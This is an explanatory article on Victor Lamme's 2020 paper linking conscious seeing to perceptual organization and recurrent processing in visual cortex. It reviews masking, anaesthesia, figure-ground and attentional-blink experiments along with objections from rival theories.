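# Victor Lamme's "Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing" (2020) and its use in assessing AI for consciousness

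## What the paper asks and how it grades visibility

*Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing* (2020) is a ten-page perspective article by Victor Lamme, a neuroscientist at the University of Amsterdam, in the journal *Frontiers in Psychology*. Lamme reports no new experiments and argues from existing results, many of them his own. He asks which operations the visual system performs only when a person consciously sees, and his answer is perceptual organization, which combines distant features into coherent objects with a spatial layout. The article does not discuss AI, but researchers who look for signs of consciousness in AI systems now cite it.

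The question arises because much of vision happens without experience. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, insist that they see nothing in part of their visual field. Yet when asked to guess whether a shape there is a square or a circle, they do far better than chance. Neurologists call this blindsight. Detecting a shape is evidently not the same as seeing it, and Lamme wants to know what makes the difference. He is looking for the neural correlate of consciousness (NCC), the minimal brain activity that suffices for a particular conscious experience, and he approaches it through the functions that activity carries out.

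Lamme covered the same ground at greater length in a 2015 book chapter, *The Crack of Dawn*. There he starts with a camera that can find a face, frame it and print the person's name underneath, but presumably sees nothing. To find the difference between the camera and a person, he borrows a method from zoology. Biologists decided whether dolphins are fish by comparing animals that everyone agrees are fish with animals that everyone agrees are mammals, finding that breathing and reproduction separate them, and then checking those traits in dolphins. Lamme's clear case of conscious seeing is an awake person describing a face in plain view, and his clear cases of its absence are anaesthesia, blindsight and images that an experimenter has thoroughly hidden. He left things that people miss because their attention is elsewhere as unclear cases. The 2020 article keeps the method, compresses the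 evidence, refers readers to the chapter for the exceptions, and gives those inattention cases a grade of their own.

### Following one image through the visual cortex

Much of the evidence comes from a single display, to which Lamme says he has "devoted a career". Short line segments fill a screen. Most slant one way, but those inside a square patch slant the other way. The patch has no outline and is no brighter than the rest, yet people see a textured square on top of a textured background that seems to continue behind it. This is figure-ground segregation, which means assigning one region of an image to an object and the rest to what lies behind it.

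When the display comes on, the retina turns the light into a pattern of contrasts and sends it, through a relay in the middle of the brain, to V1. Each neuron in V1 responds to a small part of the scene, called its receptive field, which is about one degree across, the width of a little finger at arm's length. The square is four degrees wide, so a neuron whose receptive field falls in the middle of it receives only slanted lines and signals their slant. It would receive the same lines if they belonged to the background. V1 passes its signals to higher areas, where neurons have larger receptive fields and respond to more complex things such as shapes or faces.

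This first pass is the feedforward sweep. Lamme and his colleague Pieter Roelfsema drew attention to it in *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing* (2000). They pooled 48 studies of how soon different areas respond to a sudden image, and found that activity reaches most of the cortex, including areas that control movement, within about 150 milliseconds. *Measuring unconscious cognition* explains that this gives each neuron only about 10 milliseconds to pass the signal on. Because that is about the interval between two of its impulses, the neuron has to pass the signal on with its next impulse. This leaves almost no time for feedback from higher areas to affect the leading edge of the sweep.

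Higher areas soon send feedback to lower ones, and neurons within an area influence each other through sideways connections. Together, these interactions make up recurrent processing. It changes how the neurons that first signalled slant respond to the textured square. Spalek, Unnikrishnan and Di Lollo (2023) describe these recordings in *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing*. By their account, V1 neurons in awake monkeys respond to line orientation about 40 milliseconds after the display appears. About 40 milliseconds later they respond to the boundaries of the square, and after about 40 more they distinguish the square from its background.

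According to Lamme, a neuron fires identically for figure and background until around 100 milliseconds, then fires more strongly if the lines in its window belong to the figure. Nothing inside the window has changed, so the information must have come from outside it. In a human brain, that can mean travelling across as much as 20 millimetres of V1. The neuron continues to signal the slant of the lines, since its response still depends mainly on them and the extra activity is a moderate addition.

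From this contrast Lamme built recurrent processing theory (RPT), which holds that recurrent processing in sensory areas makes the difference between unconscious and conscious perception. The claim has become stronger over time. In 2000 Lamme and Roelfsema wrote that the sweep is "probably incapable" of producing awareness and that recurrent processing is necessary for it in many cases. In *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, Mudrik, Boly and colleagues (2025), including Lamme, compared five theories, and each theory's proponent summarised their own. According to the RPT entry, recurrent processing is sufficient for experience, whether or not the person attends to the stimulus, thinks about it or responds to it. The entry lists perceptual organization, integration and inference as the key computations and classes the theory as functionalist: what matters is the functions, which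 "happen to be mediated by recurrent interactions in most brains". In the 2020 article, Lamme likewise sorts functions first and connects them to recurrent wiring only near the end.

The other display he relies on is the Kanizsa triangle, which is made of three black discs, each missing a wedge, arranged so that the gaps face one another. People see a white triangle partly covering three whole discs. Its edges seem to continue across the blank paper between the discs, and its surface looks slightly brighter than the paper around it, although the paper there has no edges and is equally bright throughout. One explanation is that the visual system favours interpretations that don't require a coincidence. Three cut discs could line up this way by accident, but a triangle in front of three whole discs is much more likely.

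Lamme uses the Kanizsa triangle to study perceptual inference, which is the filling in or reinterpretation of part of an image based on its surroundings. He uses the textured square to study perceptual organization. Both displays suit his purpose because no small piece of either image contains what people see.

### Deciding that somebody did not see

Sorting functions into conscious and unconscious requires trials on which the observer definitely saw nothing, and asking "did you see it?" is a poor way of finding them. Cautious people say no unless they are certain, and bold people say yes on a hunch. Experimenters therefore mix in trials with no target and count two things: hits, where the observer says "present" and the target was there, and false alarms, where the observer says "present" and it was not. Detection sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the difference between the two rates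 after a conversion:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Fifty per cent becomes 0, 69% becomes about 0.5 and 31% becomes about −0.5. An observer who says "present" at the same rate whether or not there is a target has a d′ of 0, whatever that rate is.

Suppose an observer completes 100 trials with a faint target and 100 without, and scores 69 hits and 31 false alarms. Then d′ is 0.5 − (−0.5), or about 1. A more cautious observer with the same eyesight might score only 31 hits but make only about 7 false alarms, so d′ would still be about 1. Counting only "yes" answers would wrongly suggest that the cautious observer had much worse eyesight.

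A d′ of 1 means that information about the target is influencing the person's answers, but it doesn't show that the person saw anything. The observer with 69 hits may sincerely say that every answer was a guess. Many experimenters therefore have observers rate each experience on the perceptual awareness scale, typically from 1 ("not seeing anything") through a weak glimpse and an almost clear image to 4 ("a clear image"). People often give a 1 to stimuli that their answers show they can detect. Lamme notes that the threshold found with this scale depends on how the labels are worded and how people interpret them.

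Confidence ratings avoid some of this problem. After each answer, the observer says how sure they are or bets on being right. In the example above, 138 answers are correct (69 hits and 69 correct denials) and 62 are wrong. If the observer is just as confident on the 62 as on the 138, they have no insight into when their vision is working, and researchers class the stimulus as metacognitively unconscious. A measure called meta-d′ puts this insight on the same kind of scale as d′, so the two can be compared directly. As a stimulus gets stronger, d′ usually rises above 0 first, then confidence begins to track accuracy, and then, at the same strength or a higher one, people start to report a glimpse.

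Lamme reserves "objective invisibility" for a d′ of 0, and wants enough trials to be sure of it. This is hard to achieve. With 100 trials of each kind, the standard error of a d′ near 0 is about 0.18, so an experimenter who measures exactly 0 still cannot rule out a true value of 0.3. Many studies do not meet this standard. In the 2015 chapter, Lamme objects to experiments that use a half-effective mask and then analyse only the trials on which people said they saw nothing, because that reintroduces response bias. He objects similarly to studies that hide an image from one eye and time how long it takes to become visible, because the observer decides when to press the button, and a hasty observer will seem to have seen the image sooner.

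### The four stages

Experimenters can stop people from seeing in many ways, and Lamme separates methods that interfere with the visual signal from those that draw attention away.

Some methods can keep a person from seeing an image however hard they try. In masking, the experimenter briefly flashes a target and immediately follows it with another image, which can make the target impossible to see. Dichoptic masking shows the two eyes versions of an image in opposite colours, which cancel out when the brain fuses them. In continuous flash suppression, one eye gets the target while the other gets a rapid stream of bright patches, and the person sees only the patches, often for seconds. In binocular rivalry, each eye gets a different picture, and only one at a time reaches awareness.

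With attention it does. In inattentional blindness, people busy with one task fail to notice something as conspicuous as a gorilla walking past. In change blindness they miss a large difference between two scenes. In the attentional blink, reporting one target makes them miss another that follows shortly after. Once they know where and when to look, they see it easily. Lamme therefore ranks unattended things as potentially visible, above anything that masking has hidden, and arrives at this ladder:

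| Stage | How the observer performs | What puts a stimulus there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fully invisible | Cannot detect it at all (d′ = 0) | Anaesthesia; also masking, flash suppression, rivalry or blindsight if d′ really is 0 |
| 2. Subjectively invisible | Detects it above chance but reports seeing nothing | The same methods and blindsight when d′ is above 0 |
| 3. Unattended | Misses it, but would see it on attending to it | Attentional blink, inattentional blindness, change blindness; also neglect, a disorder of attention |
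| 4. Visible and attended | Sees it and can report it | An ordinary clear view |

Lamme assumes two of these placements rather than measuring them. Nobody can collect hits and false alarms from an anaesthetised monkey, so he assigns everything under anaesthesia to the bottom stage. He concedes that masking rarely brings d′ down to 0, so most masking experiments on awake people are evidence about subjective invisibility, which some researchers doubt is truly unconscious. Researchers also dispute whether unattended things are unseen, or seen but not reported. Lamme thinks they are seen, but he says that sorting the functions does not depend on settling this, or on whether the stages form one scale or two independent ones.

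### Which functions can qualify

Lamme uses a rule of exclusion to get from the stages to the NCC. If a visual function runs while the person has no conscious sensation of the stimulus, it cannot be sufficient for conscious vision. If it runs only when the person has the sensation, it is a candidate for the NCC. For example, detecting slanted lines in V1 is necessary for seeing the textured square, as having eyes is, but it is not sufficient, because V1 neurons go on detecting slant in an anaesthetised monkey.

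The rule is logically sound, but it requires two things from the experiments. The sensation must really have been absent, which is why d′ and the awareness scale matter so much. The function must also have run in the same form as in normal sight, which is hard to guarantee. Lamme points out that people with blindsight usually discriminate line orientations worse than people who see the lines. If a weak version of a function fails to produce experience, the full-strength version might still produce it. The rule is less useful for showing that a function does generate experience. A function that vanishes whenever the stimulus becomes invisible might generate the experience or only accompany it, and Lamme grants that showing a function to be both necessary and sufficient is hard in practice.

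Lamme also restricts the search to visual functions. He excludes attention, metacognition, report and "access" (making visual information available to other processes such as memory and language), on the ground that researchers already use them to tell the stages apart. If an experimenter defines "seen" as "the observer can report it", the finding that report goes with seeing is true by definition. The restriction avoids this circularity, but it also rules out these functions from the start, although some rival theories place consciousness in them.

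## Which visual functions disappear when a stimulus cannot be seen

### Features and categories

The early visual cortex extracts local features, such as a line's slant, colour and direction of motion, from the retina's signals. Higher areas pool these features into categories, so that some neurons respond to any face and little else. Lamme calls these operations feature extraction and categorization. He ranks both lowest in his hierarchy of visual functions because they continue under anaesthesia and masking. Some combining of features also continues, because it is built into the wiring of V1. Many neurons there respond most strongly to lines of one slant moving in one direction.

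Detecting a face does not require consciousness. The *Categorization* section of Lamme's 2015 chapter collects the evidence. Dehaene and colleagues showed people a masked digit, then asked whether a second, visible number was above or below 5. An unseen 7 changed how fast they answered, so their brains must have registered its value. Moutoussis and Zeki hid faces and houses by dichoptic masking, and the brain regions that specialise in each category still responded selectively.

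The evidence for more ambitious claims about unconscious processing is weaker. The chapter also cites a finding that hidden scenes with an out-of-place object, such as a cook taking a chessboard out of the oven, break through flash suppression sooner than ordinary ones. But according to *Induction of Kanizsa Contours Requires Awareness of the Inducing Context* (2016), researchers have failed to replicate several results in the flash-suppression literature, which includes claims of unconscious reading and arithmetic. The brain may also process hidden images less well than visible ones. *The role of awareness in shaping responses in human visual cortex* (2023) cites evidence that higher areas respond more variably to invisible objects, and that selectivity for slant drops when binocular rivalry hides a pattern. This slightly weakens the case for excluding these functions, because Lamme's rule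 excludes a function only if it runs in its normal form when the stimulus is hidden.

*The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022) describes a long dispute over whether blindsight, seemingly the most dramatic evidence, is unconscious vision or just very poor conscious vision. One patient was accurate only on trials where she reported at least some awareness, which suggests poor conscious vision. Another patient, GY, could name the direction of an arrow in his blind field but fell to chance when he had to give the opposite answer, as if he couldn't use the information deliberately. Some patients also feel that something is there. Signals can reach higher areas by routes that bypass V1, and these routes may strengthen after an injury. Blindsight is therefore better evidence of what a damaged and partly rewired brain can do than of what happens during the first pass of signals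 through an intact one.

### Illusions under flash suppression

Next, features start to influence one another. Lamme distinguishes interference, where the brightness or colour of one region changes how a neighbouring region looks, from perceptual inference, which produces the edges of the Kanizsa triangle.

Harris, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2011), in *Contextual Illusions Reveal the Limit of Unconscious Visual Processing*, tested one illusion of each type. A grey disc looks brighter on a dark background than on a light one. The researchers showed one eye two identical grey discs on a background that ran from black to white, and showed the other eye flashing patterns with two holes, so that people saw the discs but not the background. The hidden background still changed how the discs looked. On 74% of the trials where people reported no background, they picked the disc on the dark side as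 brighter. When asked which side of the background was darker, they were right only 51% of the time, which is chance.

For the Kanizsa triangle, the experimenters hid the notched discs and left the space between them visible. Seven people judged whether the triangle pointed left or right. They were right 97% of the time when everything was visible and 51% of the time, about chance, when the discs were hidden. The 2016 study of Kanizsa contours reached the same conclusion.

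An experiment by Wang and colleagues in 2012 points the other way. They hid the whole figure and timed how long it took to break through the flashing patterns. According to *Conscious awareness is required for holistic face processing*, the Kanizsa arrangement emerged sooner than a control arrangement. Lamme's objection to timing a button press applies here, whereas Harris and colleagues used forced choices, so theirs is the better evidence. The two experiments also tested different things. Hidden discs might be grouped in a way that makes them emerge sooner without producing an illusory edge across visible space.

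A further problem for both results is that flash suppression weakens visual signals even under anaesthesia, when there is no awareness to remove. Bahmani, Murayama and colleagues (2014), in *Binocular Flash Suppression in the Primary Visual Cortex*, found that a related technique slightly changes V1 activity in both awake and anaesthetised monkeys. In mice, *Continuous flash suppression responses in mouse visual cortex* (2026) reports strong suppression of 127 neurons under anaesthesia. The Kanizsa triangle may therefore vanish because too little signal gets through to build it, rather than because building it requires consciousness.

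Lamme also cites a 1998 study by Marcel, in which people with blindsight reported Kanizsa figures when one of the discs fell in their blind field. He takes this to mean that the illusion is partly unconscious in origin, though the patients could see the other discs. Results are also mixed for colour constancy, which lets people judge a surface's colour under different lighting. Lamme excludes some kinds of inference and keeps others as candidates for the NCC, including the inference behind the Kanizsa triangle.

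### Figure and ground

The evidence is more consistent for the textured square. The visual system has to group the matching lines in a field of slanted lines, separate the two groups and assign one of them to an object. The sign of this is late extra activity in V1 neurons responding to lines in the square, which Lamme first reported in 1995.

*Integration*, another section of the 2015 chapter, describes experiments showing that the extra activity matches what an observer would see. Zipser and colleagues used differences in depth to make the same patch of texture look either like a square floating inside a moat or like background behind a frame. Neurons fired more when the patch was the figure, even though the lines in their receptive fields were identical in both cases. *Separate processing dynamics for texture elements, boundaries and surfaces* (1999) reports that the extra activity fills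 in the middle of the square after the early response to its edges.

Lamme and his colleagues then removed conscious sight in several ways. For *Figure-ground activity in primary visual cortex is suppressed by anesthesia* (1998), they used implanted electrodes to record from V1 in monkeys while the animals were awake and again under anaesthesia. The displays showed figures that differed from their background in slant or motion. Anaesthesia abolished the extra activity for the figure but did not affect the neurons' basic tuning.

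In a masking experiment, monkeys looked towards a textured square that appeared on the left or right, and a jumble of other textured squares soon replaced it. When the jumble followed within 50 milliseconds, the monkeys chose at chance and the extra activity was absent. At longer delays, the monkeys' accuracy and the extra activity recovered together. V1 neurons responded vigorously to the slant of the lines at every delay. Fahrenfort and colleagues found a similar pattern in people in 2007, using scalp electrodes. According to *Common-onset masking terminates the temporal evolution of orientation repulsion* (2021), masking in the 2007 study disrupted late activity in early visual areas but spared the earlier feedforward activity in higher areas.

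Masks and drugs change many things besides awareness, so a 2001 experiment by Supèr, Spekreijse and Lamme is especially useful. Monkeys had to look at a textured figure when one appeared and keep their eyes still on the 20% of trials without one. On about 8% of the trials with a figure, they kept still anyway, and the extra activity was missing even though the display was the same. But it is hard to know what the monkeys experienced. They may have kept still because they saw nothing, because their attention had lapsed, or because they were not sure enough to move.

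### Part of the job continues under anaesthesia

*Dependence of contextual modulation in macaque V1 on interlaminar signal flow* (Zhu, Oh and colleagues, 2026) complicates this picture. The team recorded from V1 in two anaesthetised monkeys while showing them black or white squares eight degrees wide, placed so that one edge crossed the neurons' receptive fields. By moving the square to the other side of that edge and swapping the colours, they changed which side the object was on while keeping the image within several degrees of the receptive fields the same.

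Of 621 neurons, 133 (21%) responded differently depending on which side of an edge the object was on, about the same proportion as others have found in awake monkeys. This sensitivity, called border ownership, is a basic part of telling figure from ground, because an edge belongs to the object and not to what lies behind it. Lamme's chapter allows that some effects of context survive anaesthesia, but says they are largely confined to distances barely beyond the receptive field. In this experiment, however, the information came from further away.

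Zhu and colleagues suggest that their results differ from the 1998 study's because the two signals have different causes. The border ownership signal appears 10 to 35 milliseconds after a neuron starts responding, while the extra activity in the middle of a figure appears only after about 55 milliseconds. The squares in their study also stood out by brightness, which makes the task easier than grouping lines by slant. Only 37 of the neurons preferred the same side regardless of the direction of contrast, so for most of them the signal depended on the kind of edge.

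Even so, Lamme's rule excludes border ownership, because it continues under anaesthesia. He would have to narrow his claim from perceptual organization in general to its later steps, such as filling in a surface. Zhu and colleagues also think feedback from higher areas probably drives the border-ownership signal. If they are right, some recurrent processing in the visual cortex occurs without consciousness, and proponents of RPT need to specify which kind matters for consciousness.

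### Detecting a face and seeing one

Lamme's chapter describes a 2012 experiment in which Fahrenfort and colleagues combined categories and grouping. They drew faces using only differences in the slant of lines and showed them to both eyes. In one condition, the lines slanted differently in the two eyes' images, and the face disappeared when the brain fused them. In another, the face stayed visible after fusion.

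The fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, distinguished faces from other images equally well whether the faces were visible or invisible. A computer program trained to recognise its response to visible faces could also recognise its response to invisible ones. Only visible faces produced strong interactions between the face area and earlier visual areas, and only visible faces produced more activity for the figure than for the background.

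Lamme uses this to explain how detecting a face differs from seeing one. A face neuron responds much the same to faces of any colour, size or expression, so its activity indicates little more than that a face is present. Someone who sees a friend's sad face sees its colour, shape, position and expression as belonging to one thing. Neurons in different places carry those details, and according to Lamme, recurrent processing joins them. The experiment supports part of this account by showing that detection isn't enough for seeing and that extra interactions accompany seeing, but it did not test whether those interactions bind a face's colour to its expression.

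### Why grouping is thought to need feedback

Sideways connections within V1 carry some of the information a neuron needs about the rest of the square. They mostly link neurons that respond best to the same slant, and the links are strongest between neurons that are close together or lined up. These connections therefore tend to group things that are similar, near each other or on a smooth line. But they are about ten times slower than the connections between areas. Neurons in higher areas have receptive fields large enough to cover the whole square, and can send signals back to all the V1 neurons whose receptive fields lie inside it.

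Lamme and colleagues tested this division of labour by removing a belt of higher visual areas from a monkey's brain. V1 still responded more strongly at the edges of the square, but no longer in the middle. Roelfsema and colleagues built a model to explain this, in which neurons that prefer the same slant inhibit one another through sideways connections, making the edges stand out, and feedback from higher areas then raises activity across the interior. Results were less clear with less drastic interventions, such as chemically silencing V2, the area next to V1, which left short- and medium-range effects of context intact.

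In *Is it all about distance, or time?*, Lamme concludes that how sophisticated a function seems has little to do with whether it needs consciousness. Recognising a face seems harder than separating two textures, but the brain may have evolved dedicated feedforward wiring for it. Grouping an arbitrary set of lines takes many exchanges between distant neurons.

A model can separate figure from ground without feedback. Supèr, Romeo and Keil (2010), in *Feed-Forward Segmentation of Figure-Ground and Assignment of Border-Ownership*, simulated three layers of neurons with connections running only forwards. (Supèr had led the 2001 experiment on missed figures.) *Feedback Enhances Feedforward Figure-Ground Segmentation by Changing Firing Mode* (2011) explains how this works in a similar model. Each neuron receives excitation from one point and inhibition from a wide area around it. Because the background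 covers a large area, the neurons responding to it suppress each other, while those responding to the smaller figure stay active. This works only if the figure is smaller than its surroundings, and a simulation cannot show that brains work this way. It does show that figure-ground segregation can occur without recurrent processing, so a theory of consciousness might have to choose between the two.

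### Switching the late activity off

Most of the recordings so far show that the late activity correlates with seeing, but not that it helps cause it. The activity might be a by-product of seeing, or of the attention that a visible object attracts, and a mask could disrupt the activity and perception independently. To find out whether the brain needs this activity to see, experimenters have to interfere with it directly.

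Kirchberger, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *The essential role of recurrent processing for figure-ground perception in mice*, used optogenetics, a technique in which light switches genetically modified neurons on or off within milliseconds. When they let the first V1 response through and silenced the later phase, mice could no longer separate figure from ground properly. Silencing higher areas reduced the extra activity in V1, as expected if feedback helps to produce it. They also traced part of the local circuit, and found that figures excited one class of inhibitory neuron and quietened another, which released V1's main output neurons from inhibition.

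A follow-up, *Contextual drive of neuronal responses in mouse V1* (Kirchberger, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023), found that V1 neurons respond to what surrounds their receptive fields even when the receptive fields themselves are empty. These responses began late and were strongest in the layers that receive feedback.

Mice may not be good models for people here. *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation* (2023) describes a task in which a patterned figure moved in the opposite direction to its background. People, macaques and mouse lemurs could pick out the figure whatever its pattern, but mice struggled, and with natural textures they resorted to memorising the patterns. Silencing experiments are also hard to interpret. In *Performance in even a simple perceptual task*, Goldbach, Akitake and colleagues (2021) found that mice need their secondary visual areas even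 to notice a change in contrast, so a mouse that fails a task when those areas are silenced has not necessarily lost a grouping ability. Kirchberger and colleagues partly avoid this problem by measuring the effect in V1 itself.

Experiments on people support the same conclusion, though less precisely. In *Two critical periods in early visual cortex during figure–ground segregation*, Wokke, Sligte and colleagues (2012) used magnetic pulses to disrupt V1 and V2 at different moments after an image appeared, and identified two periods when figure-ground segregation depended on these areas. *On the Necessity of Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition* (2021) tested 60 people with objects on increasingly cluttered backgrounds. Recurrent processing mattered when people had to separate the object from a complex scene, but the first pass may be enough for an object on its own.

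Together these studies provide good evidence that brains use recurrent processing to separate figures from backgrounds, but much less evidence about consciousness. A mouse that fails the task can no longer use some information, but nobody knows whether it has also lost an experience.

### The objection that the first pass is enough

*V1 as an egocentric cognitive map* (Linton, 2021) argues against Lamme's article and defends nearly the opposite view. Linton proposes that visual experience most likely arises from feedforward activity in layer 4 of V1, where signals from the eyes arrive. Feedback adds judgements about what we see, much as learning to read changes what we understand from a page without changing how the ink looks. On this view, grouping is a kind of thinking, and so is perceiving the Kanizsa triangle. Linton argues that if the triangle's edges really looked brighter, physically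 darkening them should be able to cancel the effect, but there is little evidence that it can.

Linton's main argument is that failing to detect something doesn't mean failing to experience it. Suppose a screen fills your view and becomes lighter in steps too small to notice. You miss each of the three steps from the first shade to the fourth, but you would have noticed at once if the screen had gone straight from the first to the fourth. Your experience must therefore have changed during steps you couldn't detect. So Linton says we can't conclude that nobody saw a masked figure just because it went undetected. He adds that Lamme treats people who miss a change between two scenes as having seen it, and has only behaviour to justify treating masking differently.

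The example is a problem for ordinary detection thresholds but not for Lamme's strictest criterion, a d′ of exactly 0. In the standard model, sensitivities to successive steps add up. A step with a d′ of 0.3 could easily go unnoticed in a 100-trial experiment, but three such steps would give a d′ of 0.9, which would be hard to miss. If each step had a d′ of 0, the total would still be 0, and the fourth shade would be indistinguishable from the first. But masking experiments seldom meet this criterion, so Linton's point does weaken much of their evidence.

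Anaesthesia is harder for Linton to explain. V1 neurons in anaesthetised monkeys keep their preferences for slant and motion, so if feedforward activity were enough for conscious vision, the animals should be seeing. He could answer that this activity produces experience only in an awake brain, but then he would need to say what being awake adds, and feedback is an obvious candidate. Linton also cites mice as support because he says they lack the higher visual areas that recurrent processing would require. But Kirchberger and colleagues found figure-ground signals in higher visual areas of the mouse brain, and silencing those areas weakened the figure-ground signals in V1.

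Lamme and Linton still disagree about what counts as seeing. Lamme holds that the square standing out from its background is part of the visual experience, while Linton holds that the experience contains only the lines, from which we infer the square. Asking people what they see will not easily settle this, because both theories predict that they will report a square.

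## Why Lamme ties seeing to perceptual organization, and what rivals answer

Masking and anaesthesia stop the brain from organizing a scene, but that is only half of Lamme's case. The other half depends on whether the visual system still groups what people miss in plain view because they are attending to something else. If inattention also stopped grouping, grouping might just accompany attention or report, and Lamme would have little reason to tie it to seeing.

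### What happens to things that people overlook

According to Lamme, attention changes how strongly visual neurons respond but not what they do. The neurons respond less to an unattended line but remain just as selective for its slant. Responses to unattended faces also weaken without disappearing. For grouping, he relies most on an experiment that hid the same figures in two ways, by masking them and by drawing attention away from them.

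In that experiment, Fahrenfort, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016), in *Perceptual integration without conscious access*, asked people to look for two black shapes in a rapid stream of red ones. Each black shape was either a Kanizsa figure or a control with similar parts but no illusory surface. When the second black shape came 300 milliseconds after the first, people often failed to detect its surface, an effect called the attentional blink. Detection recovered when the gap was 600 milliseconds or more. The researchers also strongly masked the second black shape on half of the trials.

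They then trained a computer program to tell Kanizsa figures from controls using electrical activity from 64 electrodes on the scalp. The program did best on activity about 264 milliseconds after a shape appeared, mostly from the back of the head. Its accuracy across figures also predicted how well people detected the figures' surfaces, accounting for 61% of the variation.

Both masking and the blink made people worse at detecting the surface, but only masking clearly impaired the program. With a strong mask, it could no longer identify Kanizsa figures, though it could still detect differences in local contrast from activity at about 90 milliseconds. During the blink, its accuracy did not fall significantly, but a later signal, at about 406 milliseconds, fell as people's answers became less accurate. The researchers concluded that during the blink the brain had built the illusory surface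 but had not made it available for report.

The study had only 11 participants, and a drop too small to reach significance may still be real. When the researchers trained the program on responses to the first black shape instead, the blink did reduce the signal at 264 milliseconds. Strong masking also hurt performance far more than the blink did, so it may have been the more powerful manipulation.

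Noorman, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms*, dealt with this problem by adjusting the mask until their 30 participants did equally well under masking and the blink. Participants' confidence also tracked their accuracy equally well in both conditions. This time both manipulations reduced the signal at 200 to 250 milliseconds, but masking reduced it more. They then separated activity specific to the illusion from activity that also occurs when ordinary line segments line up. Masking abolished the illusion-specific activity, while the blink had no significant effect on it, although the statistical support for no effect was weak. Inattention therefore seems to leave much more of the integration intact than an equally disruptive mask does.

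Lamme also cites a 2014 brain-scanning study he conducted with Vandenbroucke and others, which found the same neural representation of Kanizsa figures whether or not people attended to and reported them. But as Fahrenfort and colleagues point out, the researchers did not ask for reports until after the scan, so people may have seen the figures and forgotten them. For figure-ground segregation, Lamme relies on recordings from monkeys in a change-detection task and a 2001 study by Scholte, Spekreijse and Lamme, which found signals of scene segmentation during inattentional blindness. He mentions both only in passing. The most detailed evidence about inattention therefore concerns the Kanizsa illusion rather than the textured square on which he built his theory.

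### The argument and its missing premise

Lamme does not set out his argument formally, but it can run as follows:

1. A visual function that operates while a person has no conscious sensation of the stimulus is not sufficient for conscious seeing.
2. Feature extraction and categorization continue when masking or anaesthesia makes a stimulus invisible, but perceptual organization does not.
3. Perceptual organization continues when people miss a stimulus because they are not attending to it.
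4. People consciously see those unattended stimuli, even though they do not report them.
5. So perceptual organization occurs when people consciously see a stimulus and is absent when they do not.
6. Perceptual organization also explains why people experience a unified scene, which makes it the best candidate for the function that generates conscious seeing.

Lamme tries to do without the fourth step. He can sort the functions without it, but his conclusion depends on it. If unattended stimuli are unconscious, then perceptual organization occurs without consciousness, and Lamme's rule excludes it along with feature extraction. No visual function would be left to take its place, because in his view attention adds only cognitive functions, which he excluded at the outset.

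In an October 2016 version of their preprint, Fahrenfort and colleagues described the figures that people missed during the blink as "objects that do not enter consciousness". If that description is right, their experiment is evidence against Lamme. In the 2017 journal version, they concluded instead that integration can occur without "access consciousness", which leaves open whether people experienced the figures, and so whether the experiment counts against Lamme.

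### Whether people see what they overlook

Lamme thinks people consciously see objects they overlook, partly because attention can reveal an overlooked object but not a well-masked one. In 2004 he used this difference to define unconscious stimuli as those we cannot report "even when attended to", a definition Michel and Doerig quote in *A new empirical challenge for local theories of consciousness*. But what people would see if they attended doesn't settle what they experience when they don't, because attending may itself produce the experience.

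Lamme also argues that masking disrupts visual processing while inattention leaves it complete. This difference is good evidence that people miss masked and unattended things for different reasons. But to conclude that people see the unattended things, he has to assume that complete visual processing is enough for seeing, which is what he is trying to establish.

In *Non-Attended Representations are Perceptual Rather than Unconscious in Nature*, Vandenbroucke, Sligte and colleagues (2012) studied sensory memory, a brief, high-capacity store that holds visual information before attention selects from it. People remembered more when the items formed Kanizsa figures, and the benefit was larger in sensory memory than in working memory, which holds the few attended items. The team, which included Lamme, inferred that people experience unattended items. The result is good evidence that the brain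 organizes those items, but someone who thinks that organization can be unconscious will accept that evidence and still reject the inference.

Proponents of global workspace theory take that position. On their view, information becomes conscious when a network of frontal and parietal areas makes it available throughout the brain. In a 2006 paper, Dehaene and colleagues, who developed the theory, call well-processed but unattended stimuli "preconscious". Lamme cites that paper in support of his own label, "potentially visible".

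The matter is harder to settle from behaviour in Noorman and colleagues' study, because people detected masked and blinked figures equally well and had equal insight into their accuracy. Anyone who says that people saw more in the blink condition has to appeal to the stronger neural signal, and so assume that this signal indicates experience. Noorman and colleagues leave the question open.

In *A new low*, Kozuch defends recurrent processing theory in a way that conflicts with Lamme's defense. He discusses an earlier study of the attentional blink by Sergent and colleagues, in which visual areas were more active from about 180 milliseconds when people saw the target than when they missed it. Kozuch takes this to suggest that missed targets were never processed recurrently, so the theory doesn't imply that people saw them. Lamme thinks they were processed recurrently and that people did see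 them. Either account would protect the theory, but they can't both be right about the same missed target. The partial loss of signal that Noorman and colleagues found doesn't fit either account well.

Lamme acknowledges "an apparent stalemate of opinions" and hopes that further arguments and experiments will end it.

### Unity and the rival theories

Lamme also argues that a neural correlate of consciousness should help explain what experience is like. He takes four aspects of experience from the neuroscientist Anil Seth: it is unified and varied, it has a point of view, emotions and bodily states shape it, and it involves intention and agency. Lamme says perceptual organization explains the first because it joins separate features into a coherent whole. He does not think having a point of view explains how something unseen becomes seen, since the same "I" is present whether or not a person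 notices an object.

Grouping lines into a square explains the unity of an object, but it doesn't explain the unity of a whole experience. Someone who looks at a cup while hearing traffic has one experience that includes both. Lamme grants that a global workspace could combine vision with other senses, emotions and plans, but he says this is a higher level of integration than the one that marks the start of seeing.

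It is also unclear how much integration requires consciousness. *Windows of Integration Hypothesis Revisited* (Hirschhorn, Kahane and colleagues, 2021) examines the idea that the brain can combine some information unconsciously but needs conscious access to combine it across larger stretches of space, time or meaning. *Object relations are processed with, but not without, awareness* (2025) reports that people process the relation between two objects only when they are aware of them, which fits this idea. Lamme can accept a link between consciousness and wide integration, but the hypothesis ties this integration to conscious access, which he distinguishes from seeing.

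Higher-order theories hold that people see something consciously only when another part of the brain represents the visual state. Lamme objects that this cannot explain unity, because the visual system has finished uniting the features before the extra step occurs. A higher-order theorist can reply that visual processing determines what a person would see, including how its parts fit together, while the extra representation determines whether they see it. On this view, one would expect cases like an overlooked Kanizsa figure, where the brain has a unified representation of the figure but the person does not experience it.

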